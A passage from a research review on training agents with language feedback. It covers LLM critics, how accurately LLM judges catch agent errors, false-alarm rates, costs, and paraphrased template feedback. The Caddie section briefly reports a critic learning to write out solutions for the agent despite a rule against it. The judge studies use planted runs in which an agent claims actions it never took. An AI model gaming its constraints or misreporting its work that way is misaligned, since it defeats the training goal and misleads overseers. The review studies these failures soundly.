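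The gain over earlier methods was smaller. With fixed goal positions, the arm succeeded in an average of 80.0% of trials across ten tasks, compared with 76.0% for FuRL, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, and 37.0% for an agent with only the sparse task reward. The improvement over FuRL came from two tasks, where success rose from 80% to 100%. With five training runs per task, that could mean one more successful run in each. When the goal positions varied, the success rate was 70.4%, compared with 64.6% for FuRL. Six tasks improved, but more than half of the total gain came from the button task. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *LAGEA* also reports a 17% gain on a second set of robot tasks.

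### Teaching a small model to judge

Calling a large model throughout training is expensive. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) collected a limited number of judgements from GPT-4 and trained a much smaller model to reproduce them.

A policy that had learned from demonstrations attempted tasks, and its observations were converted into text. GPT-4 then read stretches of 20 steps, each with the task, the actions and their results, and judged whether the player was on the right track and, if so, which steps had helped. A typical answer was "yes" followed by a list of step numbers. A model with 770 million parameters, called the language feedback model, learned from these answers to predict whether any single step was productive. The policy then made new attempts, the feedback model marked the productive steps, and the policy was trained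 to repeat them.

Zhong and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), ScienceWorld (science experiments simulated in text) and Touchdown (following directions through Google Street View). The table gives the percentage of tasks the policy completed in environments it had not seen in its original training.

| Policy learned from | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
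|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Demonstrations and actions chosen by GPT-4 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Demonstrations and its own steps that the feedback model approved | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| The same, plus one round of practice in the test environments | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |

GPT-4 was much better at judging actions than at choosing them. When it acted by itself, without examples, it completed only 1% to 3% of the tasks. Copying its actions made the policy worse in two of the three environments, while using its judgements improved the policy in all three. Zhong and colleagues point out that ScienceWorld has a very large number of possible actions at each step, and judging one action is no harder when there are many alternatives.

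The small model did not always match its teacher, GPT-4. Its F1 score, which is high only when the model approves most of the steps GPT-4 approved and few others, was 93.2 in ALFWorld, 83.7 in ScienceWorld and 43.9 in Touchdown. Because these scores measure agreement with GPT-4, a step that both models misjudged counts as correct.

Errors in the text descriptions may be one reason for the low score in Touchdown. In ALFWorld, the descriptions are templates filled in from the simulator's state, so GPT-4 reads true statements about the kitchen. In Touchdown, an image-matching model picks the closest phrase for each part of a photograph and can name things that aren't there.

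The policy still improved in Touchdown. This may be because the feedback model approves only steps the policy has already taken, so a wrong approval mostly reinforces a mistake the policy already makes. A wrong action from GPT-4, by contrast, adds a new mistake to the training data.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a version that explains its verdicts, as in "Yes. The player correctly takes the candle". Its F1 scores fell by only one or two points, but F1 measures just the yes-or-no verdict, so a correct verdict with a made-up reason would not lower the score.

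### Critics that learn from whether their advice helps

Because an LLM agent can read a critique directly, researchers can train a critic on what happens next. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Caddie, which starts an agent on a task, such as answering a question that requires several searches, and pauses it at a random step. The critic reads the record so far and writes 16 critiques, each containing a diagnosis and some advice. The agent then continues from the same point 16 times, once with each critique.

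A critique earns a reward of 1 if the agent goes on to succeed and 0 if it fails. Suppose four of the 16 continuations succeed. The mean reward $\mu$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 0.43. Training weights each critique by

$$\hat{A} = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

which gives +1.73 for the four that led to success and −0.58 for the rest. The critic becomes more likely to write critiques like the four and less likely to write critiques like the others. The agent itself doesn't change.

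The critic and the agent it trained with each have 4 billion parameters. In the tests below, the agent decided when to ask for advice, up to three times. The questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question requires several facts to answer.

| Critic | MuSiQue, passages supplied | MuSiQue, searching Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| The same 4B model without critic training | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
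| Kimi K3, a much larger model, without critic training | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Caddie | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

A critic's training mattered more than its size. Without training, even a strong model could give advice that sounded sensible but misled the agent. When Kimi K3 advised a 27-billion-parameter agent on airline customer service, the agent's success rate fell from 74.4% to 62.5%, although the same pairing did better on retail tasks.

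Caddie rewards critiques for being useful, but its training doesn't check whether they are true. A false diagnosis that happens to make the agent search again gets as much reward as a correct one. The prompt forbids the critic from solving the task, but Polezhaev and colleagues found that on problems that need no interaction with an environment, a critic can still learn to write out the solution for the agent to copy.

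Li and colleagues train the agent as well as the critic, in a method called ECHO. The agent makes an attempt and receives a score $s_o$ between 0 and 1. The critic writes eight critiques, and the agent makes a new attempt with each. If a new attempt scores $s_r$, the critic's reward for that critique is

$$r_c = \ln\!\left(\frac{1 - s_o + \eta}{1 - s_r + \eta}\right), \qquad \eta = 0.1.$$

The logarithm rewards the critic more for improving attempts that already score high. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. A plain difference would reward both equally, giving the critic less incentive to find the last small flaw in a nearly perfect attempt. Replacing the logarithm with the plain difference lowered the final score by 3.3 points in WebShop, an online shopping simulator, and by 4.3 in ScienceWorld.

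An agent might do better simply because it got another try. To check for this, Li and colleagues had the agent retry without a critique. Late in training on WebShop, retrying raised the score by an average of 0.2 points without a critique and 7.5 points with one.

### Why a fixed critic goes stale

A fixed critic can become less useful as the agent improves. Early in training, a household agent may try to put something in the fridge without opening it, and a general reminder helps. Once the agent has learned to open the fridge first, the reminder is distracting, and the agent needs feedback on rarer and subtler errors.

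Li and colleagues found that their critics' feedback became more specific as training progressed. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort critiques from different stages of training on WebShop. General advice fell from 62% of critiques early on to 9% late in training, while critiques of specific errors rose from 13% to 42%.

They also repeated the training with a critic that stayed fixed. These are the final scores for a 4-billion-parameter agent. DeepSearch is a question-answering task that involves searching.

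| Critic during training | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Fixed | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Trained alongside the agent | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the agent did worse with a fixed critic than with no critic. Li and colleagues suspect that it followed off-target advice too closely. A 7-billion-parameter agent, however, did worse with the fixed critic only in ScienceWorld.

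This comparison probably overstates the effect of staleness. The fixed critic seems to have had no critic training, so some of the gap may reflect its lack of skill from the start. The training curves are better evidence. On WebShop, the agent with the fixed critic did well early and then fell behind, as expected if the advice was becoming outdated.

In a cleaner test, Polezhaev and colleagues took a Caddie critic that had raised an agent's success on MuSiQue by 25.3 points, then trained the agent without the critic until it stopped improving, at 49.7%. The old critic added only 2.0 points to this better agent's success, while a new critic that had trained with the improved agent added 13.9. The improved agent could therefore still benefit substantially from feedback, but the old critic could no longer provide much useful feedback.

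The result did not hold when the agent searched Wikipedia. There, the old critic added 4.8 points and the new one 3.7, a difference well within the margin of error. The new critic may have been at a disadvantage because it had trained only with supplied passages. An old critic can remain useful, but a developer who keeps one should check from time to time that it still helps.

### Measured error rates

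Higher success rates show that feedback helped, but the feedback may still have been inaccurate. To measure accuracy, a researcher has to know what the agent did wrong, for example by adding the mistakes on purpose.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) did this with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handled each request correctly, and a program then changed one step in some runs, for example by issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. This produced 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Several judges then looked for problems in the runs.

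| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program with eight rules | 66.7% | 0% |
| 14B model that checks every step | 85.7% | 0% |
| The same 14B model, shown only the request and the final reply | 61.3% | 33% |
| 8B model that checks every step | 99.0% | 100% |

A detection rate means little by itself. The 8B model caught nearly every fault, but it did so by flagging 397 of the 400 runs, so it would be useless as a critic. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that read only the reply could not tell those runs from correct ones, even though it flagged many of them.

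A scalar penalty only requires the judge to detect a fault, but written feedback also requires it to give the right reason. The 14B model found 257 faults but gave the wrong type for 74 of them, or 29%. Some of those answers were close to correct, since the categories overlap. Still, a critic with this record would correctly tell the agent that something went wrong, but often give the wrong explanation.

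The 14B model also missed most faults in which the reply contained an invented promise, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. It caught 18% of these, and nearly all of the ones it caught contained the same one of four invented sentences.

Real mistakes were harder to find than planted ones. Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 requests itself. The rule checker and a check of the outcomes found faults in 13 of these runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. When the same model judged the runs step by step, it flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops.

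Both language models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Their error rates are therefore more relevant to cheap critics, the kind most people can afford to run throughout training.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) also found that judges need to see more than the result. Ghafouri planted errors in 416 runs by medical agents that work with patient records and tested six open-weight models as judges. When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Showing them the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall performance and made them worse at noticing misreported clinical values, perhaps because a confident explanation makes a wrong value look right.

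These studies measured verdicts on office and medical tasks, so their figures may not apply to sentences about a robot or a gridworld. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the attempts it reads, and so may not carry over from one agent to another. An agent's attempts also change as it trains, so a developer who measures a critic's accuracy at the beginning can't assume it will stay the same.

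### When half the warnings are false

Even if a critic's error rates stay fixed, a larger share of its warnings will be false as the agent makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a critic catches 95% of mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of good steps. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and 5% of them are mistakes, the critic will on average flag 47.5 of the 50 mistakes and 47.5 of the 950 good steps. Half its warnings will be false, even though it judges 95% of all steps correctly.

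In general, if a share $p$ of steps are mistakes, the critic catches a share $c$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of good steps, then the share of warnings that are correct is

$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}.$$

Here is what happens to the same critic as the agent makes fewer mistakes:

| Steps that are mistakes | Correct warnings per 1,000 steps | False warnings per 1,000 steps | Share of warnings that are false |
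|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 285 | 35 | 11% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

This is another reason to expect a fixed critic to become misleading as the agent improves. Even if the critic is as accurate as before, the agent makes fewer mistakes for it to find, so a larger share of the errors it reports will tend to be false alarms. An agent that learned early in training to rely on the critic would be wrong to do so later.

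The false-alarm rate matters most in this calculation, and it is hard to measure precisely. Mohammadi's 14B model raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, all of its warnings would be correct at the observed rate of zero. At 3.6%, only 55% would be correct, or 9% for the version that saw only the final reply. It would take about 1,000 correct runs without a false alarm to be confident that at least nine in ten warnings were right.

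A correctly programmed templated rule almost never raises a false alarm, so its warnings stay reliable however rare the agent's mistakes become.

### False praise

A critic can also approve an action the agent should not have taken. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied this error in vision-language rewards, where a model rewards the agent according to how well its recent behaviour matches an instruction. An undeserved reward is much like undeserved praise, although the model in this set-up doesn't write feedback.

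In tests of two such reward models across three games, including a gridworld task from BabyAI, agents with these rewards scored on average 41% and 49% lower than agents whose only extra reward was for exploring new situations. In the gridworld they scored 12.4 and 19.4, while an agent with no extra reward scored 24.9. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the first goal is to fetch a key, the agent earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

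The scores relied on similarity between vectors, and two very different outcomes can have similar descriptions. The models gave high scores to attempts that did the right things in the wrong order or completed only half of an instruction. They did so even when Huang and colleagues added "do not" to the instruction.

To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues built two artificial reward models, each making only one kind. One failed to reward some of the correct sub-goals. The other rewarded every correct sub-goal but also gave a small reward of 0.1 at some wrong locations. The wrong rewards did more damage because they encouraged the agent to go somewhere unhelpful, while a missing reward only left it to keep searching.

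Their remedy makes the reward harder to earn. The agent gets it only once per instruction and only when the score passes a high threshold, minus a deduction for instructions the model detects too often. If the model detects ladder climbing 80% of the time, a new detection earns 0.2 instead of 1. This raised the gridworld scores to 37.5 and 33.6 but lowered scores in Crafter, a survival game.

If this result carries over to sentences, a critic should praise cautiously. Li and colleagues' prompt already bans praise, though they say this is to keep the focus on improvements. Zhong and colleagues' feedback model gives only approval, but they use that approval for imitation, where a wrong "yes" probably does less harm. False criticism of good steps is a separate problem, which Huang and colleagues' experiment did not cover.

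### What it costs

A paraphrase pool takes almost no compute, because an LLM writes it only once. With 8 templates and 80 rewordings of each, the pool has 640 sentences, which the program can reuse in any number of training runs. A live critic has to generate new feedback for as long as the agent trains.

| Method | When the language model runs | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase pool | Once, before training | 640 sentences |
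| Zhong and colleagues | Once, to label examples for the small model | 100,000 tokens of GPT-4 output per benchmark |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | After every attempt | At least 2,000 calls in a run of a million steps |
| Li and colleagues | Throughout training | 11% to 25% more training time |
| Polezhaev and colleagues | To train the critic, then whenever the agent asks | 16 continuations for each training situation |

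Writing the critiques can take only a small share of training time. In Li and colleagues' system, it took 8 to 10 seconds of training rounds that lasted between 231 and 649 seconds. Most of the time went on the agent's new attempts, which an agent without a critic also needs. The critic added time mainly because the agent had to read longer text. LLM agents are already slow and expensive to run, so adding a critic increases the total only modestly.

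For a small gridworld policy, the critic would need far more compute than the agent. Mohammadi's 14B judge took 10.4 seconds to review one short run on a workstation. At that speed, commenting once on each of the 12,000 attempts in *FOSSIL* would take about 35 hours, and commenting on a million attempts would take about four months. Commenting on every step would take even longer.

Asking the same model for more verdicts may not improve accuracy. Mohammadi took a majority vote of three verdicts from the 14B judge, which tripled the cost with no measurable gain in accuracy, because the model usually made the same mistake each time.

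### Rules for the facts, models for the words

A hybrid can combine the accuracy of rules with an LLM's flexible wording. In the simplest design, a detector determines the facts and the LLM only phrases the message, as with a paraphrase pool, so the feedback covers no more situations than templates would.

Using both rules and an LLM to detect problems catches more of them. In Mohammadi's test, the rules caught every fault of four kinds and none of the other two. The 14B model caught all the faults of one remaining kind, in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy, and 9 of the 50 invented promises. Together they would have caught 259 of the 300 faults, up from 200 for the rules alone, with no false alarms on the correct runs. Ghafouri reports that LLM judges combined with a rule-based checker that could read the full patient record detected 97% of the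 planted errors. However, the LLM's warnings are less reliable than the rules' warnings, so the program should record which source each warning came from.

A program could also check the LLM's claims before the agent reads them. If the LLM writes that a box blocks the way, the program can look in the cell ahead and discard the message if there is no box. This can catch only false statements that a rule can test. The program can't test a message like "You are searching inefficiently", so it must either pass it on unchecked or discard it. Discarding every message it can't check would lose much of the extra coverage that was the reason to use an LLM.

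Adding more rules to close the gap has risks. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required the agent to use its tools in a fixed sequence. The rule caught all 50 faults in which the agent looked up the order twice and raised no false alarms on the scripted runs. But when the 14B model handled requests itself, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the original checks.

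## Does varied wording make agents learn better?

Rewording templates could help agents learn more from the same message, even though it doesn't make the templates cover more situations. In the main experiment on this question, Xi and colleagues trained some agents on plain templates and others on GPT-4's rewordings of them, and the agents trained on rewordings did much better. Later studies of much larger robot policies found that training on varied wording helped the policies handle varied wording but didn't make them better at the tasks themselves.

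### From an expert's action to a sentence

Suppose an agent in a simulated house is looking for the recycling bin, which is to its right. The program that records the attempt also runs an expert, a planner that knows the true state of the house. Each step of the recording works like this:

1. The expert works out what it would do, which is to move right.
2. The agent makes its own move and goes left.
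3. The program compares the two moves. They differ, so it picks a critical hindsight template, "You have gone to the wrong direction."
4. The expert works out the best move from the agent's new position. This is to the right again, so the program picks the foresight template "Turn back."
5. For each template, the program draws one rewording at random from a stored pool. The agent might get "You seem to be heading away from the right route" and "Make a 180-degree turn right now."

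The situation is made up, but the sentences come from Xi and colleagues. The program skips the last step for agents that train on plain templates.

The agent in this recording is the expert with random errors mixed in at a rate of 10% to 20%, so that the recordings show mistakes and recoveries. Xi and colleagues used these recordings to train a separate agent, a Decision Transformer that sees the last 10 or 12 steps. When the error rate was above 50%, the trained agents started to copy the bad behaviour.

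### Four environments and a stand-in for a human speaker

| Environment | Task | Recorded attempts | Hindsight templates | Foresight templates | Rewordings of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGrid | Find, fetch and rearrange objects, and open bins, in a gridworld house | 100 | 20 | 9 | 70 |
| ALFWorld | Do household tasks in a text game | 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 200 |
| Messenger | Fetch a message and deliver it while avoiding enemies | 20,000 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
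| MetaWorld | Pick up a wrench with a simulated robot arm and put it on a peg | 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 180 |

The numbers of attempts come from the main text; the appendix swaps those for Messenger and MetaWorld. Xi and colleagues deliberately kept the datasets small because robotics researchers often have little data. HomeGrid is the only environment where the agent sees images, a limitation that *FOSSIL* also points out.

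In each environment, Xi and colleagues trained five agents: one with no feedback, one with hindsight templates, one with foresight templates, one with both kinds of template, and one with both hindsight and foresight feedback from the pool. The effect of wording is the difference in performance between the last two.

Human feedback would have been ideal during testing, but Xi and colleagues considered it too expensive and used GPT-4 instead. At every step, GPT-4 received the true state of the environment, the history of the attempt, and the hindsight and foresight templates that applied. It then determined whether to give feedback, what to include and how to word it. In the published examples, it merges the two templates into one sentence, gives only the foresight, or gives no feedback because the agent seems to be doing fine.

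Each agent went through five test runs of 100 episodes. These are the average rewards across the four environments:

| Training feedback | Average reward | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.95% | |
| Hindsight and foresight templates | 47.81% | 9.86 points |
| The same templates, reworded by GPT-4 | 57.95% | 10.14 points |

So rewording the feedback added about as much as giving feedback at all. HomeGrid also gives a reward of 0.5 for some sub-goals, so the figures are not quite success rates. The five runs appear to repeat only the testing, in which case they don't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

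### Did the test favour the pool?

GPT-4 both wrote the pool and played the speaker in the test. Agents trained on the pool had therefore practised on GPT-4's style of English, while agents trained on templates first encountered it in the test. That familiarity, rather than the varied wording, might explain why the agents trained on the pool did better.

Xi and colleagues checked this in HomeGrid by also testing each agent on the kind of language it had trained on. The template agent got templates, the pool agent got sentences from the pool, and the agent trained without language got none.

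| Training feedback | Reward with its own kind of language | Reward with the GPT-4 speaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.235 | 0.212 |
| Hindsight templates | 0.260 | 0.246 |
| Foresight templates | 0.305 | 0.262 |
| Both, as templates | 0.325 | 0.285 |
| Both, from the pool | 0.472 | 0.442 |

Every agent did worse with unfamiliar phrasing than with its own kind of language, but the drop was similar for all of them. The pool agent led the template agent by 0.157 with the GPT-4 speaker and by 0.147 when each had familiar language, so unfamiliar phrasing explains only about 6% of the lead with the GPT-4 speaker. The pool agent even did better with the GPT-4 speaker (0.442) than the template agent did with the exact sentences it had trained on (0.325).

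This is good evidence against the objection in HomeGrid, but Xi and colleagues did not make this comparison between templates and the pool in the other three environments. The objection looks stronger in Messenger, where the agent without language did surprisingly well and beat the agents trained on only hindsight templates or only foresight templates. Agents trained on only hindsight or only foresight from the pool did beat the agent without language. Xi and colleagues' explanation is that the agents trained on one kind of template could not extract the information from the speaker's varied sentences. If so, part of the pool's advantage in Messenger came from understanding the test language.

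Even in HomeGrid, nobody tested how the agent trained on the pool would perform when given plain templates. If it still scored 0.47, varied wording would have made it better at the task. If it scored about 0.33, the agent might benefit only when it receives varied messages during the test, which would be harder to explain.

### 882,000 strings, 180 messages

It is tempting to think that the pool agents did better because they got more information, but counting the messages shows otherwise.

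HomeGrid has 20 hindsight templates and 9 foresight templates. Ignoring the slots, a message with one of each can take at most

$$20 \times 9 = 180$$

forms. Picking one of 180 possibilities conveys at most $\log_2 180 \approx 7.5$ bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The real figure is lower, because some templates come up much more often than others.

With 70 rewordings of each template, the number of possible strings is

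$$(20 \times 70) \times (9 \times 70) = 882{,}000.$$

It takes about 19.8 bits to specify one of these strings, but the extra 12.3 bits come from the random draws. They tell the agent which of 70 phrasings the program happened to pick and nothing about the attempt. The same holds in the other environments:

| Environment | Pairs of templates | Strings with the pool |
|---|---|---|
| HomeGrid | 180 | 882,000 |
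| ALFWorld | 16 | 640,000 |
| Messenger | 16 | 102,400 |
| MetaWorld | 12 | 388,800 |

The gain from the pool is therefore a gain from wording, not from coverage.

The count is accurate only if every rewording keeps the meaning of its template, and some change it slightly. One MetaWorld template criticises the agent for not opening its gripper. The rewording that Xi and colleagues print beside it says that the gripper is closing, but a gripper that isn't opening may be still. Such slips are mostly noise, because the program picks the rewording regardless of the situation.

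They may be common, though. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) had an LLM paraphrase instructions for robots and kept only those that a separate LLM judged equivalent. One of the researchers then read 240 of the remaining paraphrases and decided that 78, or 32%, changed the task. This is one person's judgement, and excluding the 78 did not change the study's conclusions. Xi and colleagues don't describe a comparable check on their pool.

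### Would random noise do as well?

The agents receive each message as a Sentence-BERT vector. The template agent gets the same vector every time a given message comes up, while the pool agent gets vectors that vary with the wording but should be similar.

Adding random variation to the inputs is a standard way to stop a network from memorising its training data, whatever the inputs mean. Memorising should be most likely in HomeGrid, where the agent learned several types of task from only 100 recorded attempts. With templates, it could learn to associate an exact combination of view and message with the action that followed in one recording. The same combination hardly ever recurs when messages are drawn from the pool, so the agent has to rely on what the recordings have in common.

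If this is why the pool helped, GPT-4 may have been unnecessary. To test this, a researcher could take the plain template's vector and add random noise about as large as the spread between real rewordings. If the noise raised the reward from 0.325 to 0.47, the benefit would have little to do with language; if it did not, the specific ways English sentences differ would matter. Xi and colleagues credit the pool with giving agents a more flexible understanding of language, but they did not run this control, so their result fits both explanations.

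If the pool mainly prevents memorising, its advantage should also shrink as the number of recorded attempts grows. Xi and colleagues trained HomeGrid agents on 6,432 attempts for a different experiment, but every agent that got feedback got it from the pool, so there is no template agent to compare them with.

The source of the paraphrases could also matter. GPT-4 wrote all of them, and Xi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss idioms, dialects and cultural references. People also leave things out, point at objects and correct themselves. Xi and colleagues could have compared human and LLM wording in ALFWorld using the hand-written paraphrases in LLF-Bench, but they took only the templates from that benchmark for GPT-4 to reword.

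### When the feedback helps

Their remaining experiments are mostly about the content and frequency of feedback. They show what the agents use the messages for, but don't separate the effect of templates from that of rewordings.

Xi and colleagues tested how much agents learn from being told they are wrong. They compared two HomeGrid agents, one trained without language and the other trained on hindsight templates. They brought both agents to the same state, forced each to make a mistake, and checked whether its next action matched the expert's.

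| Forced mistake | No language | Hindsight templates |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the wrong way | 37.6% | 46.2% |
| Picking up instead of dropping, or the reverse | 37.4% | 41.8% |
| Opening a bin the wrong way | 23.5% | 24.8% |

Criticism helped most when it left only one likely alternative. For example, if picking up was wrong, dropping was probably right. But a bin opens by pedalling, lifting or grasping, so ruling out one of these still leaves two, and the agent gained almost nothing. A foresight message such as "Pedal to open the recycling bin" would fix that, but rewording the criticism would not.

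More frequent feedback also helped. Xi and colleagues tested agents trained on the pool, giving them feedback at a fixed share of steps, from none to all, and an empty string at the rest. Rewards rose steadily as that share increased in all four environments.

To see which tasks benefit most, they compared the efficiency of agents trained on the pool with that of agents trained without language. Their measure reduces the reward $r$ if the agent takes more steps, $L$, than the expert's $L^*$:

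$$r_p = r \times \frac{L^*}{\max(L, L^*)}$$

An agent that finishes in 25 steps where the expert needs 10 scores 0.4 instead of 1. Feedback improved efficiency most on moderately difficult tasks, and little on the easiest and hardest ones. This is plausible because an agent that already succeeds has little to gain, and one that is completely lost may not be able to use advice. However, the evidence is fairly loose because the trend comes from fitting a parabola to scattered points, and a parabola bends only once, so it can't show a more complicated pattern.

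Xi and colleagues also tested how quickly agents pick up a new task. Agents first trained on some tasks, then saw 5, 10 or 20 recorded attempts at an unfamiliar one, such as using a hammer after learning to use a wrench. Agents that had trained on both hindsight and foresight needed only 5 or 10 attempts to do about as well as the others after 20. With 20 attempts in Messenger, they scored 0.608 with the GPT-4 speaker, compared with 0.464 for foresight alone, 0.378 for hindsight alone and 0.270 for no language. All of the feedback in this experiment came from the pool, so the results show that fuller content helps agents adapt but not whether varied wording does.

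### Missing and misleading messages

An agent that relies on feedback could fail when the feedback stops or is wrong. Xi and colleagues tested both cases with agents trained on the pool. Without messages, these agents did about as well as agents trained without language, and better in some environments. When every message was redundant, irrelevant or misleading, for example because it named the wrong action or object, their rewards were still at least close to those of the agents trained without language.

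Xi and colleagues conclude that these agents don't depend too heavily on feedback. But matching an agent that never had language is a weak test of this. In HomeGrid, an agent could fall from 0.44 to 0.21 and still pass, despite losing everything it gained from the messages.

The low bar may also explain part of the contrast with *FOSSIL*, whose agents performed far worse when they got random sentences or no messages. In that paper, McCallum, Parekh and Suglia used a stricter measure, how much of its original performance each agent kept. The bad messages also differed, because Xi and colleagues put false content into familiar sentences, while the random sentences in *FOSSIL* had nothing to do with the task.

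In the frequency results, agents did better when they got more messages, so they can't have passed the misleading-message test by ignoring all messages.

### What larger policies gain

No one seems to have published a replication of the comparison between templates and the pool, although anyone could attempt one with the data in the Situated Language and Embodied Dialogue Lab's *Teachable_RL*, which is licensed for reuse. *FOSSIL* followed Xi and colleagues in making its templates more varied, but did not test the effect of that variety.

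The closest evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns instructions rather than feedback. It comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take a camera image and an instruction and output a robot's movements. VLAs are much larger than Xi and colleagues' networks, and most start from a model already trained on large amounts of text and images.

Li, Tan and colleagues ran the kind of controlled comparison that is missing for feedback. They started with OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned ten tasks in a simulator, each from a single fixed instruction. They trained one copy further on paraphrases of the instructions. Another copy got the same amount of extra training on the original wording, to show whether the extra training alone made a difference. These are the success rates:

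| Model | Original wording | Paraphrases used in training | New paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Extra training on the original wording | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Extra training on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The original model scored 38 points lower when instructions were paraphrased. Training on paraphrases, which took about an hour, eliminated this drop and also helped with phrasings in a more polite and wordy style that the model had never seen. But with the original wording, the model trained on paraphrases did no better than the others. It had learned to understand more ways of asking for the same tasks, but had not become better at doing them.

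Li, Tan and colleagues also checked that the model hadn't become robust by ignoring its instructions. When they gave it the instruction for a different task in the same scene, it completed the original task only 2.8% of the time.

*CoTinyVLA* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model with under a billion parameters. Removing paraphrases from training lowered the model's score on varied instructions from 86.9% to 74.6% but hardly changed its scores on six other kinds of variation. The 800 paraphrases came from lists of verbs, synonyms and polite phrases, so simple substitution can produce useful variety without an LLM writing each sentence.

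Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewording a robot's instructions with changing their content. When a robot failed, a vision-language model watched the video and wrote an instruction for what the robot had actually done. For example, if a robot was supposed to put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape there instead, the attempt counted as a success at "put the tape in the bowl". Robot policies trained with these new instructions needed about a fifth as many attempts to match the final performance of standard training. Merely paraphrasing the original instruction gave only a marginal improvement.

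That comparison is somewhat unfair to paraphrasing. The agent learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when every attempt fails, however the instruction is phrased. Relabelling changed the rewards along with the instructions, while paraphrasing kept the original rewards. The comparison does confirm that the content of the instructions has to be right. When Xu, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the relabelled instructions among groups of attempts, success at closing a microwave fell from 94% to 0%.

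These results make the jump from 0.325 to 0.472 in HomeGrid look unusual, though they don't contradict Xi and colleagues. OpenVLA with the original wording is comparable to the template agent with templates, and varied wording gave OpenVLA no advantage in that setting. One possible reason is that OpenVLA already succeeded 86% of the time, which left less room for improvement. Another may be that it began with broad knowledge of language, while the HomeGrid policy started from random weights and had only 100 attempts to learn from. If scarce data is the reason, small agents that learn from scratch should gain the most from a paraphrase pool.

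Policies trained on varied wording are still sensitive to wording. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) found that fine-tuning a VLA on paraphrases generally helped, but that performance still dropped severely when the language varied. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) found that training on rephrased instructions had improved one policy's success on naturally phrased requests by 20% in relative terms. But the same policy succeeded 69% of the time when told that the "purple eggplant goes on the sponge", and 8% of the time without the word "purple".

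## Can an agent trained on templates understand what people say?

An agent trained on templates can often cope with unfamiliar words if its language encoder was trained on large amounts of ordinary text. It does much worse when a phrase could refer to several things, or when a person leaves out a detail or mentions something that no template covers. Nearly all the evidence concerns instructions rather than feedback. Xi and colleagues came closest to testing feedback, but they used GPT-4 instead of a human speaker.

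### How far instructions resemble feedback

Instructions and feedback share much of their vocabulary. An encoder that represents "cup" and "mug" similarly in instructions should do the same in feedback, so results about unfamiliar words in instructions probably carry over well to feedback.

An agent usually gets one instruction per attempt, and if it misreads that instruction, it does the wrong task. Feedback can arrive at every step, so an agent that misreads one message may understand the next. But later messages help only if the agent doesn't keep making the same mistake. An agent that always takes "nope, other way" as encouragement will do worse the more often it hears this.

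People's feedback is also harder to interpret than their instructions, because much of it concerns the past. A program attaches its message to the step that triggered it, but a person may type "you shouldn't have dropped that" several steps later. The agent then has to work out which object the person means and when it was dropped. A template also normally has one fixed meaning, while a person's remark can mix a judgement with a fact, as in "good try, but the yellow ones are worthless".

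Finally, an agent can often complete its task without reading the feedback, so one that does well with people's comments may be ignoring them. For these reasons, the results below probably overstate how well feedback works, except where they concern vocabulary.

### 19 words in training, 180 from people

*Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (Hill, Mokrá et al., 2020) trained agents on template instructions and tested them on human ones. The agent moved around a simulated 3D room with three small objects, a bed and a tray. In training, a program used one template to produce every instruction, such as "Put a mug on the tray". The instructions used only 19 different words, and the agent learned to follow them by trial and error.

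To collect human instructions, Hill and colleagues showed people a red object and a white bed or tray. They told each person to ask somebody to put the red object on the white one, without mentioning the colours. The replies used 180 different words. Some contained typing errors, such as "Keep the cup in atub", and one person mistook a toy train for a tractor.

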